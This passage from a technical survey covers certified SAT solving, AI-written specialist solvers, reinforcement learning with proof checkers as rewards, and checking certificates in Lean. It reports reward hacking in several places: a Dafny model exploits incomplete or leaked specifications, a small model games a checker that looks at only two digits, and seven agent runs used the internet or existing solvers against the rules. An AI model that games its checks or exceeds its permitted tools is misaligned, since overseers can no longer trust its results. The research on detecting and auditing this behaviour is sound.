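Long simulations have a related problem. Suppose each step rotates a square by 45 degrees and encloses the result in the smallest upright box, which is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Tilted boxes or curved enclosures reduce this effect, but they cannot stop real differences between trajectories from growing. This growth makes long simulations of chaotic systems especially difficult. If differences grow tenfold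 in each unit of time, an initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 after 16 units.

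## Models that guide or write a solver whose answers are checked

A model can decide how an ordinary solver searches instead of writing the certificate itself. The solver still derives the answer and records the proof, so a bad decision by the model slows the search but cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer.

### Choices that affect only the search

Suppose a formula contains the four contradictory clauses on x and y from earlier and 100,000 clauses on other variables. If a SAT solver first guesses that x is true, it reaches a contradiction, learns the clause ¬x, and then quickly derives the empty clause. If it starts with the other variables, it may learn thousands of clauses that the refutation never uses. Those clauses are still valid, because a learned clause passes the RUP test whichever guesses led to it.

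A model can influence several choices of this kind:

- Which variable to guess next, and which value to try first. A common rule prefers variables that were involved in recent contradictions.
- Which learned clauses to keep. They rule out parts of the search but slow down propagation, so solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful.
- When to restart, which means dropping all current guesses but keeping the learned clauses.
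- Which intermediate statement, or lemma, to try to prove. The solver relies on it only after proving it.

Researchers automated such choices long before language models. SATzilla (2008) used a formula's features to predict which of several solvers would be fastest. A branching rule from 2016 learns during the run which variables contribute most to new clauses. More recently, AutoSAT had a language model rewrite a few heuristics inside a simplified solver. Sun reports that the rewritten solver beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 datasets and Kissat, a leading one, on four.

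In 2025 two projects used language models to change existing solvers more extensively. SATLUTION's agents edited whole codebases from the 2024 SAT Competition, and the resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of 2025. AE-Kissat-MAB, which combined a language model with evolutionary search, won the 2025 competition's Main track. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 327 of 400 formulas, six more than the runner-up. Its lead came from satisfiable formulas. It solved 154 unsatisfiable ones, while the best solver on those, a version of CaDiCaL, solved 161.

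The organisers did not have to trust any of this code, because they counted an unsatisfiable formula as solved only if a checker confirmed the proof within 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's time limit.

### A new solver for each family of formulas

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas. Each family had a common origin, such as one type of puzzle or one program verifier. The agent, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, received 80% of a family's formulas, and the researchers kept the other 20% to test the solvers. They prompted the agent to work out what problem the formulas encoded, solve that problem directly, and return "unknown" for any formula that did not fit.

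They ran the agent three times for each family, once per proof format (DRAT, VeriPB and DPR). DPR extends DRAT with steps that supply a witness, much like VeriPB's strengthening rules. A run took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. For each family, they picked the specialist that did best on the training formulas and compared it with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on those formulas.

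The score was the average running time, counting 1,200 seconds for each formula that a solver failed to solve within its ten-minute limit. The specialist had the better score on 121 of the 189 families. Its score was 12 times better on average (geometric mean), or 5 times better when checking time was counted for both solvers. The penalty for unsolved formulas has a large effect on these ratios, so they are not pure speed-ups. They also depend on choosing from three runs, which together cost about $111 per family. The average improvement from a single run was 4.4 times.

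One family of formulas encodes the question of whether n + 1 rooks fit on an n-by-n board with at most one in each row. They do not, by the same counting argument as for the pigeonhole formula. General solvers struggle because the formula encodes the total with many auxiliary variables instead of as a sum. The specialist solvers recover the rows and the total from the clauses and turn the counting argument into a proof. They solved all six test formulas, while the best general solver solved none.

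Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototype specialists into one general solver, which won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. They presumably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, where a solver needs no refutations. The overall winner of the Main track was satsuma-iter+kissat, according to both Green and colleagues' list and SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers have their own awards and cannot win the regular prizes.

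### Wrong answers and missing proofs

Green and colleagues ran each family's best specialist on the formulas of every other family to see how the specialists handle unfamiliar input. Most specialists quickly returned "unknown". The checker rejected answers from only seven of the about 35,500 pairings of a specialist with another family.

In six of the seven, the fault was in dpr-trim, a program that fills in the details of a proof before the verified check. It mishandled clauses that contain the same literal twice. The seventh was a real mistake in a specialist for circuit routing. It read long lines in pieces of 64 KiB and lost any minus sign that fell at the end of a piece, which turned a negative literal into a positive one. The checker caught this error, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

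A more common problem is that many specialists have no code for writing a refutation, so they can only succeed on satisfiable formulas. One example is the antibandwidth family, whose formulas encode whether the vertices of a graph can be ordered so that neighbours are far apart. The DRAT and VeriPB specialists only search for such an order, and each solved 20 of the 38 test formulas. The DPR specialist can also write refutations, and it solved 27, as many as the best general solver.

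### How the proof format limits a solver

A solver that must prove its answers can only use reasoning it can express in the proof format. Counting is the clearest example, because VeriPB can add up inequalities directly and clause-based formats cannot.

Green and colleagues' results show the effect in practice. The table gives the specialists' improvement over the best general solver for the rook problems and for a pigeonhole problem that writes each pigeon's hole in binary:

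| Proof format | Rooks, without checking | Rooks, with checking | Pigeonhole, without checking | Pigeonhole, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAT | 11,000× | 7.4× | 4,340× | 1.4× |
| DPR | 10,500× | 5.3× | 3,170× | 0.62× |
| VeriPB | 584× | 14.9× | 35,100× | 264× |

All the specialists find the answer quickly, but checking the clause-based proofs takes much longer. The pigeonhole figures come from a single test formula.

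Parity constraints, which specify whether a sum is odd or even, cause a similar difficulty. Solvers that only learn clauses can need exponentially long refutations for them, while Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. To certify an answer found by elimination, a solver has to translate each step into the proof format. The SAT Competition has an Experimental track for solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates.

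Sometimes a specialist solver writes a proof quickly, but the proof takes a long time to check. On one family, the specialist's score was 917 times better than the general solver's when checking time was excluded, but 3.6 times worse when it was included. The agent was trying to improve a score that excluded checking time, so it had little incentive to make its proofs easy to check.

### Invariants proposed by a model

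A model can also help by suggesting what to prove. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every tick, wrapping around after 7. It never reaches 7, but a proof cannot just show that no step leads from any other value to 7, because 5 + 2 = 7. The proof needs a stronger statement that also rules out 5, such as "the counter is even". This is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out 7.

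A statement is an inductive invariant if it holds in every initial state and every step preserves it. If it also implies the property being verified, it certifies that the property holds at every tick, much as a barrier certificate covers every trajectory. Each of these three conditions concerns a single state or a single step, so a SAT solver can check it and give a refutation of its negation as proof.

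In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) had language models propose lemmas for hardware designs. One design is an arbiter, a circuit that grants a shared resource to one of two requesters. The property to prove is that if the second requester is waiting while the first has the resource, the second gets it at the next tick. This is true but not inductive, because if both had the resource at once and both were still requesting it, the circuit would take it away from both. The lemma that they never have it at the same time completes the proof.

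The models also proposed lemmas that were false, irrelevant or not valid code. Peled and colleagues' program discards any lemma that fails within 30 steps. It then adds the others one at a time, starting with those that are inductive on their own, until the lemmas and the property together are inductive. For 90% of the 109 tasks, at least one way of prompting the models led to a valid proof. These included some tasks that leading verification tools could not solve. The program tries the lemmas in only one order, so it can miss a combination that would work.

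### Witnesses in verification competitions

Verification competitions ask for similar evidence. In SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, each tool returns a verdict and a witness, which a separate validator examines. If the tool reports an error, the witness describes how to trigger it; if it reports that the program is correct, the witness can list invariants for different points in the program. CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers of a kind of logical formula that can encode programs, also has a track that validates the solvers' models, which consist of invariants when the formula encodes a program.

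A correctness witness in SV-COMP can be much weaker than a certificate. *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation* (Schwarz, Ang and Mathur, 2026) points out that even an empty witness is valid for any correct program. The format expresses invariants in C, which has no way to write "for every element", so the rules cannot require that the invariants suffice for a proof. A validator may therefore have to redo much of the verification.

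Good witnesses can still help. In one of Schwarz and colleagues' examples, two threads change a shared number, and the witness adds variables that record which changes have already happened. These variables let a fast analysis prove that the number ends up at least 3, as the program requires, rather than only at least 1. The validator first checks that the variables record the changes correctly, so a misleading witness cannot make it accept a faulty program.

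Witnesses can also reduce the need to trust a translation. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CPV, a verifier that turns C programs into circuits so that hardware verification tools can analyse them. CPV could translate more than 70% of over 16,000 test tasks. When a hardware tool finds an error, CPV translates the result back into a witness for the C program, which a validator can use to confirm the error without relying on the circuit.

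### Is a model with a solver self-proving?

Verifiability depends only on what the checker accepts, so a model that calls a certifying solver can be self-proving. But that verifiability is a property of the model and solver together. For example, a model that only forwards each formula to Kissat has the same verifiability as Kissat.

Measuring the model's contribution requires running the solver with and without the model under the same time limit. On the rook problems, the specialists solved six formulas and the best general solver solved none. On a large family of circuit problems called agile, the best general solver solved 499 of 520 test formulas, and the best specialist solved 341.

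The specialists are unusual because they run without a language model. The model writes an ordinary program once for the whole family, and that program can be reused without calling the model again. In Green and colleagues' simulations, writing a specialist first was the better strategy for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

If the input is already a formula, training can improve the model's choice of strategy, its lemmas or the solver code it writes. If the input is a question in words, the model also has to learn to translate it into a formula, and the solver's certificate does not cover that translation. Peled and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the design and the property from the original task and using the model only for lemmas.

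### Speed, termination and completeness

Rejecting wrong answers with a checker does not ensure that a solver will return a correct one. For example, some specialized solvers repeatedly restart a random search for a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, they keep running until they are stopped externally.

Specialists can also fail on inputs that look only slightly different from their training examples. In a family of graph-colouring formulas, one test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, which no training formula had. The specialist's score was 14 times better than the general solver's without this formula, but 10,000 times worse with it.

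Green and colleagues also built specialists for five existing systems and tested them on new tasks. A speed above 1 means that the specialist was faster than the system's usual method on the tasks that both completed:

| System | New tasks | Completed by specialist, with checking | Relative speed, without checking | Relative speed, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan (circuit equivalence) | 16 | 8 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
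| ORFS (circuit equivalence) | 32 | 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| CBMC (C programs) | 15 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Kani (Rust programs) | 7 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conda (software packages) | 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialists, because the usual methods neither write nor check proofs. CBMC and Kani can also reuse work between related queries, which the specialists do not support. The table uses the older of Conda's two methods. The newer one was about 25 times faster than the specialist with checking.

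Certificates also cannot show how an agent built its solver. Green and colleagues audited all 567 runs and found seven in which the agent had accessed the internet or included an existing solver in its code, which the rules prohibited. The checker would still have rejected any wrong answers from these solvers, but the solvers' scores would not have measured what an agent can write from scratch. Green and colleagues repeated the seven runs.

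When an incomplete specialist returns "unknown" or takes too long, a user can run a general solver instead. About a third of the specialists already include a general search procedure for this purpose. Adding another solver does not weaken soundness, because its answers must pass the same checker.

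## Training a model with a certificate checker as the reward

A certificate checker takes little compute to run, so developers can use it to train a model as well as to test the model's answers. Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning trains a model to imitate proofs that the checker accepts. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from the ones the checker accepts.

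### Transcript learning

A transcript consists of the answer and all the messages that the prover and the checker exchange. For a certificate, it is just the answer followed by the certificate. Transcript learning has two steps:

1. Draw inputs from the distribution μ and run an honest prover on them to collect accepted transcripts. For gcds, the extended Euclidean algorithm can do this.
2. Train the model to reproduce these transcripts, one token at a time.

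Suppose a transcript has C tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities α₁, α₂, …, α_C, each based on the input and the earlier tokens. The model writes the whole transcript with probability

A = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_C

The gradient of A, written ∇A, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases A fastest. Since ∇log A = ∇A / A,

∇A = (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_C) × (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log α_C)

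Each training step moves the parameters slightly in this direction. The average of A over inputs and transcripts is the model's agreement with the honest prover. The checker accepts every transcript on which the model and the honest prover agree, so the model's verifiability is at least as high as its agreement.

A model can produce valid certificates much more often than it matches the honest prover if problems have several valid certificates, as gcd problems do. If the honest prover chose between two pairs of coefficients at random, no model could match it more than half the time, even if all the model's certificates were valid. It therefore helps if the honest prover always chooses the same certificate for a given problem.

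Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning succeeds under these assumptions:

- Agreement is a concave function of the parameters, so it has no local peaks where training could get stuck.
- Changing the parameters by a small amount changes the logarithms of the token probabilities by at most B₁ times that amount.
- Some choice of parameters, of size less than B₂, gives an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
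- The prover sends at most C tokens.

Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a set of lecture slides by one of the co-authors, writes the required number of training examples as

N ≥ 4 × (C × B₁ × B₂ / ε)²

The trained model's expected verifiability is then at least 1 − ε. However, agreement is generally not concave for neural networks, so the theorem does not guarantee that training a real transformer will work.

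### Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback

The other method does not need an honest prover. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input from μ.
2. Let the model write an answer and a certificate.
3. Run the checker.
4. If the checker accepts, change the parameters to make every token the model wrote more likely. If it rejects, leave them unchanged.

On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability:

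∇ver = E[Acc × (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log α_C)]

Acc is 1 if the checker accepts and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs and the model's own transcripts. The product of probabilities is missing because the sampling already accounts for it. For example, the model writes a transcript of probability 0.1 in a tenth of its attempts. The checker can be any program because the method doesn't differentiate it. The method rewards every valid certificate, whether or not an honest prover would have chosen it. Amit and colleagues leave its convergence to future work.

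They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method. However, RLVR often uses weaker checks than a certificate checker, such as whether an answer matches a known one or whether code passes a set of tests.

### The gcd experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. The inputs were pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, with smaller numbers more likely. The model had to write the gcd and the two coefficients that certify it. On 1,000 new pairs, the results were as follows:

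| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not measured |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The checker never accepts a wrong gcd. After plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs.

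The number encoding probably explains part of this gap. Amit and colleagues wrote numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This is often enough to guess the gcd, but the coefficients depend on the whole sequence of divisions, and a small error in either one invalidates the proof.

Training the model to write intermediate steps before the certificate almost closed the gap. For 46 and 39, the certificate is −11 and 13, because −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The model learned to write the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before giving these coefficients, including the remainders 46, 39 and 7 and the quotients 1, 5 and 1. A simple program removes these steps before the check, so a certificate with the right coefficients passes even if the steps contain a mistake.

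The models did more than copy the algorithm. Amit and colleagues varied how many of its steps the training data included, and every model proved more answers than it could have by carrying out only that many steps.

The single reinforcement learning run took a month and four days on one graphics card, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The size of reinforcement learning's benefit is unclear. The table of results suggests an increase from 60.3% to 78.3%, but the text describes one from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives the starting point as 48%.

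### When accepted proofs are rare

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback learns nothing from rejected proofs. If the checker accepts each attempt with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average for each accepted proof. Suppose that every token must be right and that the model gets each one right with probability 0.99:

| Tokens in the certificate | Chance of acceptance | Average attempts per accepted proof |
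|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 23,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.00000019% | 540 million |

An untrained model does far worse. If it chose each token at random from 210 possibilities, it would need about 86 trillion attempts on average to write a particular six-token certificate.

Many developers use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group of K attempts is useful:

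1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p = 0.5 but only 8% when p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves some of the time.

The simplest remedy is to start with imitation. Amit and colleagues suggest using transcript learning until the model proves a reasonable share of its answers, then switching to reinforcement learning. SLyM's training also began with solved examples.

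### Choosing the certificate first

Training by imitation requires proofs that the checker accepts, and these can be hard to find. Sometimes a program can avoid the search by choosing a certificate first and then constructing a problem that the certificate solves. The linear programs in *A²utoLPBench* were generated this way.

Amit and colleagues use prime numbers as their example. Pratt's certificate for a prime p requires the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find. A generator can instead choose the factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 211, which is prime, so the generator keeps 211 together with the factorisation of 210. The factors 2 and 7 give 15, which it discards. About one in 115 odd 100-digit numbers is prime, so the generator does not need many attempts.

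The disadvantage is that the generator determines which problems the model sees. If it chooses only small prime factors, p − 1 is easy to factor for every prime p in the training data. The model may then do well on similar primes but fail on typical ones, for which p − 1 often has a very large prime factor. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn patterns in how the problems were constructed instead of a general method. They recommend using varied generators and testing the model on problems from other sources.

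For primes, this bias can be avoided. In 2003, Adam Kalai published a simple method for generating uniformly random numbers together with their factorisations. Adding 1 to each number and keeping the results that are prime gives an unbiased sample of primes. Other domains may have no such method. The bias lowers verifiability on real inputs but does not affect soundness.

### Feedback on individual steps

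A proof assistant can also report where a proof fails. Kim and Yun (2026) used this information to train two seven-billion-parameter models in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and the failed tactic and all later ones receive −0.1. The later ones count as failures because they build on an invalid step.

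These rewards supplement the usual reward for a complete proof. Every tactic in a failed proof gets a negative reward, so the model cannot gain reward by writing valid steps that do not complete the proof.

On miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean, the first model solved 56.7% within 64 attempts before this training. Rewarding only complete proofs raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, while rewarding both complete proofs and steps raised it by 2.5 points, to 59.2%. Step rewards alone gave 56.8%. The second model improved only from 57.2% to 57.8%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the first model did not improve within 64 attempts. Step rewards seem to help a little, at least for small models like these, which date from 2024 and 2025.

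The time limit for checking also affected the results. A five-second limit did worst because Lean could not finish checking many fairly simple proofs. A 15-second limit worked best overall and sometimes did better than a 30-second one. Kim and Yun suggest that the 15-second limit encouraged concise proofs.

### A reward that rose without better programs

Tan trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether a program meets a formal specification. Before training, the model's average reward on 265 validation problems was 0.022, so at most 2.2% of its programs passed, or about one in 45.

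To give the model more to learn from, Tan used partial credit. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it compiled but did not pass, and 0 otherwise. This can favour programs that never pass over programs that sometimes do. If ambitious programs pass 5% of the time and otherwise fail to compile, they earn 0.05 on average, while programs that compile but never pass earn 0.1.

The average validation reward rose to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500, the training reward had increased from 0.595 to 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539. Tan interprets this as overfitting to the training problems.

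The model was also exploiting weak specifications, which is a form of reward hacking: it increased its reward without doing the intended task. Tan inspected its answers to five validation problems and found two main causes:

- **Incomplete specifications.** One problem described a packing task, but its specification only required the result to be nonnegative. The model returned 0.
- **Leaked answers.** Another specification defined a helper function that computed the required area, a × b − a − b + 1. The model called the function.

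Dafny was correct to accept both programs, because they met their specifications. Tan's reward function already rejected programs that altered the specification or switched off verification, but it could not check whether the specification described the intended task.

Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. Removing the easy exploits had made the reward more meaningful but also much rarer. The initial reward on these problems was only 0.003, which means at least 333 attempts per accepted program. The validation reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

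In another experiment, a larger model received Dafny's error messages and could make up to four attempts at each problem. The share of validation problems it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. But it rarely repaired a program that had failed. In the validation logs, 87 of 90 successes came on the first attempt. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model submitted almost nothing afterward.

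These experiments are informative about rewards but not about how well current models write verified code. GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, had already solved 66.9% of the full Dafny benchmark without this training.

### Compilers, formulas and linear programs

In *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), Fang, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen-3B with GRPO to optimise LLVM code, basing part of the reward on whether Alive2 found the new code equivalent to the old. Alive2 has limits on loops and can time out, so this reward can accept faulty rewrites and miss valid ones. Lean proofs like those of Liao and colleagues avoid the limit on loops but usually take minutes to produce, which is slow for training.

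*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), an early approach to satisfiability, trained a network without proofs, using only labels for whether each formula had a solution. When every unsatisfiable formula in the training data contained a small contradiction, the network learned to find the variables involved. Identifying these variables can help a solver construct a refutation, but the network does not write one.

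Using a proof checker as the reward would be difficult because refutations are long. It would also make errors in the checker especially dangerous. Random attempts are far more likely to find an exploit like lrat-check's one-line false proof than a valid refutation, and training would then reinforce the exploit.

Linear programming has neither problem. The repair formula makes every predicted bound valid, so the reward can be the bound's tightness, and the network can learn how to improve from even a poor first attempt.

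### Learning from a checker that makes mistakes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a checker accepts some wrong answers. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p × (1 − q). Training increases p, but q can increase too. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

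In general, the reward rises while correctness falls when

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′ > 0

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. Two effects can increase q. Wrong answers that the checker accepts receive the same reward as correct ones, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. Training on correct answers can also make similar wrong answers more likely.

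Whether training improves correctness therefore depends on what share of accepted answers is wrong at the start. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no program can detect the problem from the training record alone, however much data it has. Two tasks can have the same checker even if every accepted answer is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Because the checker gives the same verdicts in both, the records of answers, rewards and parameters look the same.

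Auditing some of the accepted answers can establish whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to make known errors less likely, and adjust each update so that it does not slow the growth in acceptance.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training included audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when it included audits of a quarter of them, 95.2% were. The experiment deliberately made cheating easy, so these figures show how severe the problem can become, but not how common it is.

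With a sound certificate checker, q is zero and the reward equals the share of answers that are both correct and proved. Audits should focus on the checker and the problem statement if they might contain mistakes. In Tan's experiment, for example, auditors would have to compare the specifications with the intended tasks, because rerunning Dafny would give the same verdicts.

When no sound checker is available, training can skip doubtful updates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit-First VAPO* that shrinking an update does not help if it points in the wrong direction. Their method applies the update, uses a second checker or skips the update, depending on how reliable the first checker's verdict seems. In a test on school mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the method applied 41% of the proposed updates. Of those, 7.0% pointed the wrong way, compared with about 9.6% when the same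 number of updates was chosen at random.

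## Specialised certificates and general formal proofs compared

An AI prover can justify an answer with a specialised certificate, such as the multipliers for a linear program or the clauses of an LRAT proof, which a checker built for that kind of problem verifies. The prover can instead write a proof in a general system such as Lean or Isabelle, where one program, the kernel, checks proofs on any subject.

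### One claim in both forms

The earlier system, x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + 3y ≥ 13 with x and y nonnegative, has no solution. The specialised certificate for this is the pair of multipliers (3, 1). With a few multiplications and additions, the checker derives 3y ≤ −1, which is impossible because y is nonnegative.

In Lean, the prover has to state the claim as a theorem before proving it:

```
theorem no_solution (x y : ℝ) (hy : 0 ≤ y)
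    (h1 : x + 2*y ≤ 4) (h2 : 3*x + 3*y ≥ 13) : False := by
  linarith
```

The first two lines state that for any real numbers x and y, the three conditions lead to a contradiction. (The proof doesn't need x ≥ 0.) The last line calls linarith, a program that searches for multipliers and turns them into a proof from basic laws of arithmetic. The kernel checks that proof, which is much longer than the one-word call to linarith.

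For this claim, the multipliers are the better choice. They are shorter and faster to check, and a linear programming solver finds them directly. The checker needs only a few lines of code, and it takes the system itself as input, so nobody has to restate the claim.

Lean can handle a wider range of claims than a multiplier checker. If 4 is replaced with n and 13 with 3n + 1, the multipliers (3, 1) still give 3y ≤ −1, so the system has no solution for any n. A multiplier checker can confirm this for only one n at a time, whereas linarith can still prove a single Lean theorem that covers every n.

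Lean's kernel is more complex than a multiplier checker, but users can rely on the same kernel for every subject. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) emphasises that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently. Independent checks are useful because kernels can have errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean.

### Running a verified checker inside Lean

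A proof assistant can also check specialised certificates, most obviously by turning each step of the certificate into a step of a Lean proof. The proof then grows with the certificate. Szeider (2026), in *PBLEAN*, tried this with VeriPB certificates. A 233-line certificate took 20 seconds, and a 554-line one did not finish within a minute.

The alternative is called reflection. Someone writes the checker as a program in Lean and proves the following theorem about it once:

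For every problem F and certificate w, if check(F, w) returns true, then F has no solution.

For each new certificate, Lean runs the checker and, if it returns true, applies the theorem. A bad certificate can make the check fail but cannot lead to a false theorem. With reflection, the 554-line certificate took 1.3 seconds and a 62,924-line one took 200 seconds. CakePB, which runs outside Lean, checked the longer one in under a second.

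In return for the extra time, the user gets a theorem that other proofs can build on. Szeider's main examples are Paley graphs, which have a prime number p of vertices, numbered from 0 to p − 1. An edge joins two vertices if their difference leaves the same remainder as some nonzero square when divided by p. The largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them has 6 vertices for p = 97 but only 5 for p = 101. An existence witness and an imported refutation prove each value, and Lean combines the two values into a theorem that the maximum can fall as p grows. Szeider also proved in Lean that the solver's inequalities describe the graph problem correctly. A bare verdict on the inequalities would establish neither result.

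### What compiled code adds to the trusted base

PBLean achieves these times by compiling the checker to machine code and running it outside Lean's kernel, which runs programs slowly. It records the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the run. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and runtime system, neither of which anyone has verified. If a compiler error made the checker return true for an invalid certificate, Lean could accept a false theorem. Lean lists the axioms behind each theorem, so users can see whether a proof depends on compiled code.

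*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) uses reflection to check an LRAT certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the certificate. The soundness theorem holds for any incoming data, including data from a malicious solver. Streaming adds only 171 lines of trusted code, which read the data. In tests with 13 deliberate faults, such as changed hints and cut-off files, Lean produced no theorem.

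The table compares the processor time, in seconds, with that of two verified checkers that run outside Lean:

| Certificate size | lrat_isa | cake_lpr | Streamed into Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 MB | 0.14 | 1.95 | 3.24 |
| 276 MB | 0.72 | 8.26 | 13.1 |
| 58.7 GB | Not reported | 2,560 | 3,110 |

On the 276 MB certificate, Lean took about 15 times as long as lrat_isa when both read the same compact format. Lean took only about 20% longer than cake_lpr on the largest certificate. However, cake_lpr has a smaller trusted base in one respect, because its proof of correctness extends to its machine code.

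The largest completed theorem is that any way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 312 red or blue gives three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. The certificates total 25.9 TB. Solving took 4,045 hours of processor time and importing took 1,087. Lean also checked the translation from colourings to clauses. The theorem depends on more than 914,000 axioms about compiled runs, but they all rely on the same compiler, so their number adds little to what a user has to trust.

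A larger import did not produce a usable theorem. It was already proved that among any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider solved the problem again and streamed 174 TB of certificates into Lean, but his version of the tool gave the incoming data the same name in every run. Under the resulting axioms, the same data refuted many different formulas, and the axioms contradicted one another. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Szeider does not claim the theorem. The tool now uses a separate name for each run, but correcting the result would mean solving the whole problem again.

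### Certificates that the kernel checks itself

Some certificates are small enough to check without compiled code. *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound* (Siddique and Mian, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. A Kochen–Specker system is a set of directions in three-dimensional space that nobody can label with 0s and 1s while following two rules: two perpendicular directions can't both be 1, and any three mutually perpendicular directions must include exactly one 1. The smallest known system has 31 directions, and computer searches have shown that every such system has at least 24.

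One of these searches used z3 to exclude graphs whose vertices cannot be assigned different directions so that every edge joins two directions at right angles. Z3 gave no proofs for these exclusions. Siddique and Mian produced certificates for 180 graphs, including every graph on the search's published lists of exclusions. Each certificate divides the problem into cases by factoring polynomials or writing them as sums of squares, then derives a contradiction in each case, such as two different directions coinciding.

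The kernel checks most of these certificates in about half a second each, and those for the seven largest graphs in about 1.8 seconds. To make this possible, Siddique and Mian rewrote the checker's arithmetic so that it never reduces fractions to lowest terms, because the kernel computes greatest common divisors too slowly.

Stating the claim in Lean also exposed gaps in the published account. Several graphs are impossible only because the directions must all be different, so the theorem has to include that condition. Siddique and Mian counted 43 final candidates with 23 directions, while the original paper reported 41. The difference does not affect the bound of 24, but Lean has not yet checked the whole proof. Two candidates remain unresolved, and the certificates for the combinatorial part of the search take up more than 40 TB.

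### Why every program can be certifying in principle

The theorem of McConnell and colleagues that every deterministic program can be made certifying also relies on general proofs. The certifying version attaches a formal proof of the program's correctness and a record of the run to each answer. If every input is legal, this version always halts.

A precondition can make a certifying algorithm impossible. Suppose the task is to run a given program and return its output, on the precondition that the program halts. An ordinary interpreter does this, but a certifying algorithm must halt on every input, even when the given program runs forever. McConnell and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then returns a different output from the one the algorithm gives. Such tasks have only weakly certifying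 algorithms.

McConnell and colleagues had set out to prove the opposite, that some programs cannot be made certifying without losing efficiency. They now take the theorem as "strong moral support" for anyone looking for a certificate. The theorem helps little in practice because most complex solvers have no formal correctness proof.

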